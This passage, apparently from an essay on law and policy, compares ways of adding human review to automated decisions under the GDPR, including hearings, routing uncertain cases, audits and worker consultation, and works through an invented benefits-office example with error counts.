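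This arrangement would give people a chance to explain themselves, which Mashaw thinks they are owed. The evidence for it is indirect. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a hearing raised fairness ratings about as much whether an algorithm or a human decided. Tax advisers and doctors already do something similar when they turn a person's account into a form that software can use. Crootof and colleagues call this an interface role.

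The mistaken-reversal rate should be low, because a listener who feels sorry for a cheat cannot reinstate him. The cheat would have to get a false fact into the record. But the correction rate cannot exceed the share of errors that come from wrong facts, because rerunning the model on a correct record produces the same bad prediction.

The model must also have an input for the new fact. Under Robodebt, a student who had worked for only half the year could have shown a listener every payslip, and averaging would still have produced the same false debt. Entering the earnings for each fortnight would have removed the debt. Michigan's software similarly could not account for what people had intended.

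The strongest objection to this design is that the listener is powerless. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who can only reply that the system permits no other result. Such a clerk can hear a person out but isn't responsible for the outcome. Where Article 22 guarantees human intervention, European law would probably not accept this as the only safeguard. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, argue that human intervention on request exists so that people can contest the decision. In their reading, the human makes a second decision, which can take the person's view into account. An organisation could move closer to this by letting the listener override the model when its answer still looks absurd, but it would then have to accept some mistaken reversals.

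### People before and above the individual case

Lazcoz and de Hert think human intervention does little good as an individual right, and want organisations to prove that it works. They point out that nobody can tell from a single decision whether a reviewer has automation bias, but a pattern of decisions can give more evidence.

They would look for that pattern through the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR already requires this written study of risks for many automated systems, including those in which a human makes the final decision. The organisation would record who can intervene, at what stage and with what authority, and would then keep checking whether the intervention made decisions fairer or more accurate. If staff were just applying the machine's results, the organisation would have to try another way of dividing the work between them and the machine. If nothing helped,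 the decisions would count as solely automated, and Article 22 would ban them unless an exception applied.

An organisation could do this by measuring how often its reviewers correct the machine's mistakes and how often they mistakenly reverse its decisions. But if a machine is so accurate that reviewers cannot improve on it, the rule would allow an organisation to use it only under an exception. A more immediate problem is that organisations mostly carry out these assessments themselves and have a strong incentive to find their own reviewers effective. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge this limit. The GDPR also requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate".

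Adams-Prassl (2025) thinks the right to a human decision has failed. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, he proposes replacing the general ban with separate rules for each field. People would help shape a system before an organisation uses it, which he calls involvement "before the loop". Humans would also be "above the loop", regularly reviewing the system's overall effects, and people could still challenge individual decisions afterwards.

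*Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) proposes detailed rules for employment. Employers would have to tell workers' representatives how their systems work, answer further questions within a month and assess each system's impact every year. Workers would also gain a right to accurate decisions made by valid methods, which is close to Huq's proposal. As an example of early involvement, Adams-Prassl cites the telecommunications company BT, which consulted its repair workers when it designed software to assign their jobs. The software saved money and left the workers some say over their schedules. This is encouraging, but there was no similar system designed without the workers to compare it with.

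Consultation serves the democratic claim that people should take part in governing themselves. But it suits a unionized workforce better than benefit claimants, who may have nobody to represent them. Even if a driver's representatives approved the software, he may still want to know why it closed his account.

Adams-Prassl would ban automated dismissal in all circumstances, to keep a human in the most serious decisions at work. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 already requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. A ban this narrow sacrifices much less accuracy than a duty to check everyone. On the imaginary platform with 10,000 drivers, a human would review only the 240 the software flagged for suspension, the group it is most often wrong about. The review would also benefit honest drivers who would never have appealed.

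### Three designs in one benefits office

In this invented example, software decides 10,000 benefit claims. It approves 7,000, of which 400 are invalid, and refuses 3,000, of which 600 are valid, for a total of 1,000 errors. The benefits office has enough staff time to examine 600 cases. The office can offer an ordinary review on request or try one of three other designs.

- **Review on request:** 600 people ask, and the software was wrong about 200 of them. Reviewers correct half of the errors and reverse a tenth of the correct refusals.
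- **Hearing, then a new run:** The same 600 people ask. Half of the wrong refusals come from wrong facts, and listeners put right 80 percent of those, so the correction rate is 40 percent. They accept a false fact that changes the result in 2 percent of the correct refusals.
- **Routing:** Reviewers see the 600 claims about which the software is least sure. It was wrong about 240 of them, 140 refusals and 100 approvals. The reviewers have the same rates as in an ordinary review.
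- **Audit:** Auditors examine 600 random refusals and find about 120 wrong ones. About 30 of these have the same cause, a payroll feed that counts some wages twice. The office repairs the feed and runs every claim again, which removes 150 wrong refusals.

Under the break-even condition, a review lowers total error if the mistaken-reversal rate divided by the correction rate (w/c) is below the odds that the software was wrong.

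| | Odds that the software was wrong | w/c | Wrong refusals left | Wrong approvals | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No human | | | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Review on request | 0.50 | 0.20 | 500 | 440 | 940 |
| Hearing, then a new run | 0.50 | 0.05 | 520 | 408 | 928 |
| Routing | 0.67 | 0.20 | 550 | 366 | 916 |
| Audit | | | 450 | 400 | 850 |

The audit does best here because it finds a fault that affects many people. If the 600 wrong refusals had 600 different causes, the auditors would have no common fault to repair, and the total error would stay near 1,000. The result for routing also depends on how well reviewers judge the uncertain claims. If those claims are hard for people as well, so that reviewers correct 40 percent of the errors but reverse 30 percent of the correct decisions, w/c rises to 0.75 and the total error to 1,012.

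The hearing leaves fewer errors overall than the ordinary review, but 20 more wrong refusals. The ordinary review does less harm if refusing a valid claim is more than 1.6 times as bad as paying an invalid one. A wrong refusal may be many times as bad for someone who cannot pay the rent without the benefit.

The office could also combine an audit with hearings. Suppose the people helped by the repair had been as likely to complain as anyone else. After the repair, 550 people would ask for a hearing, 150 of them wrongly refused. Only 50 of those 150 would have a wrong fact on file, because the audit would already have dealt with many such cases. Listeners would correct 40 errors and add 8, reducing the total from 850 to 818. The office would need nearly twice the staff time to remove these 32 errors, but 550 people would have had a hearing, including the 400 it was right to refuse.
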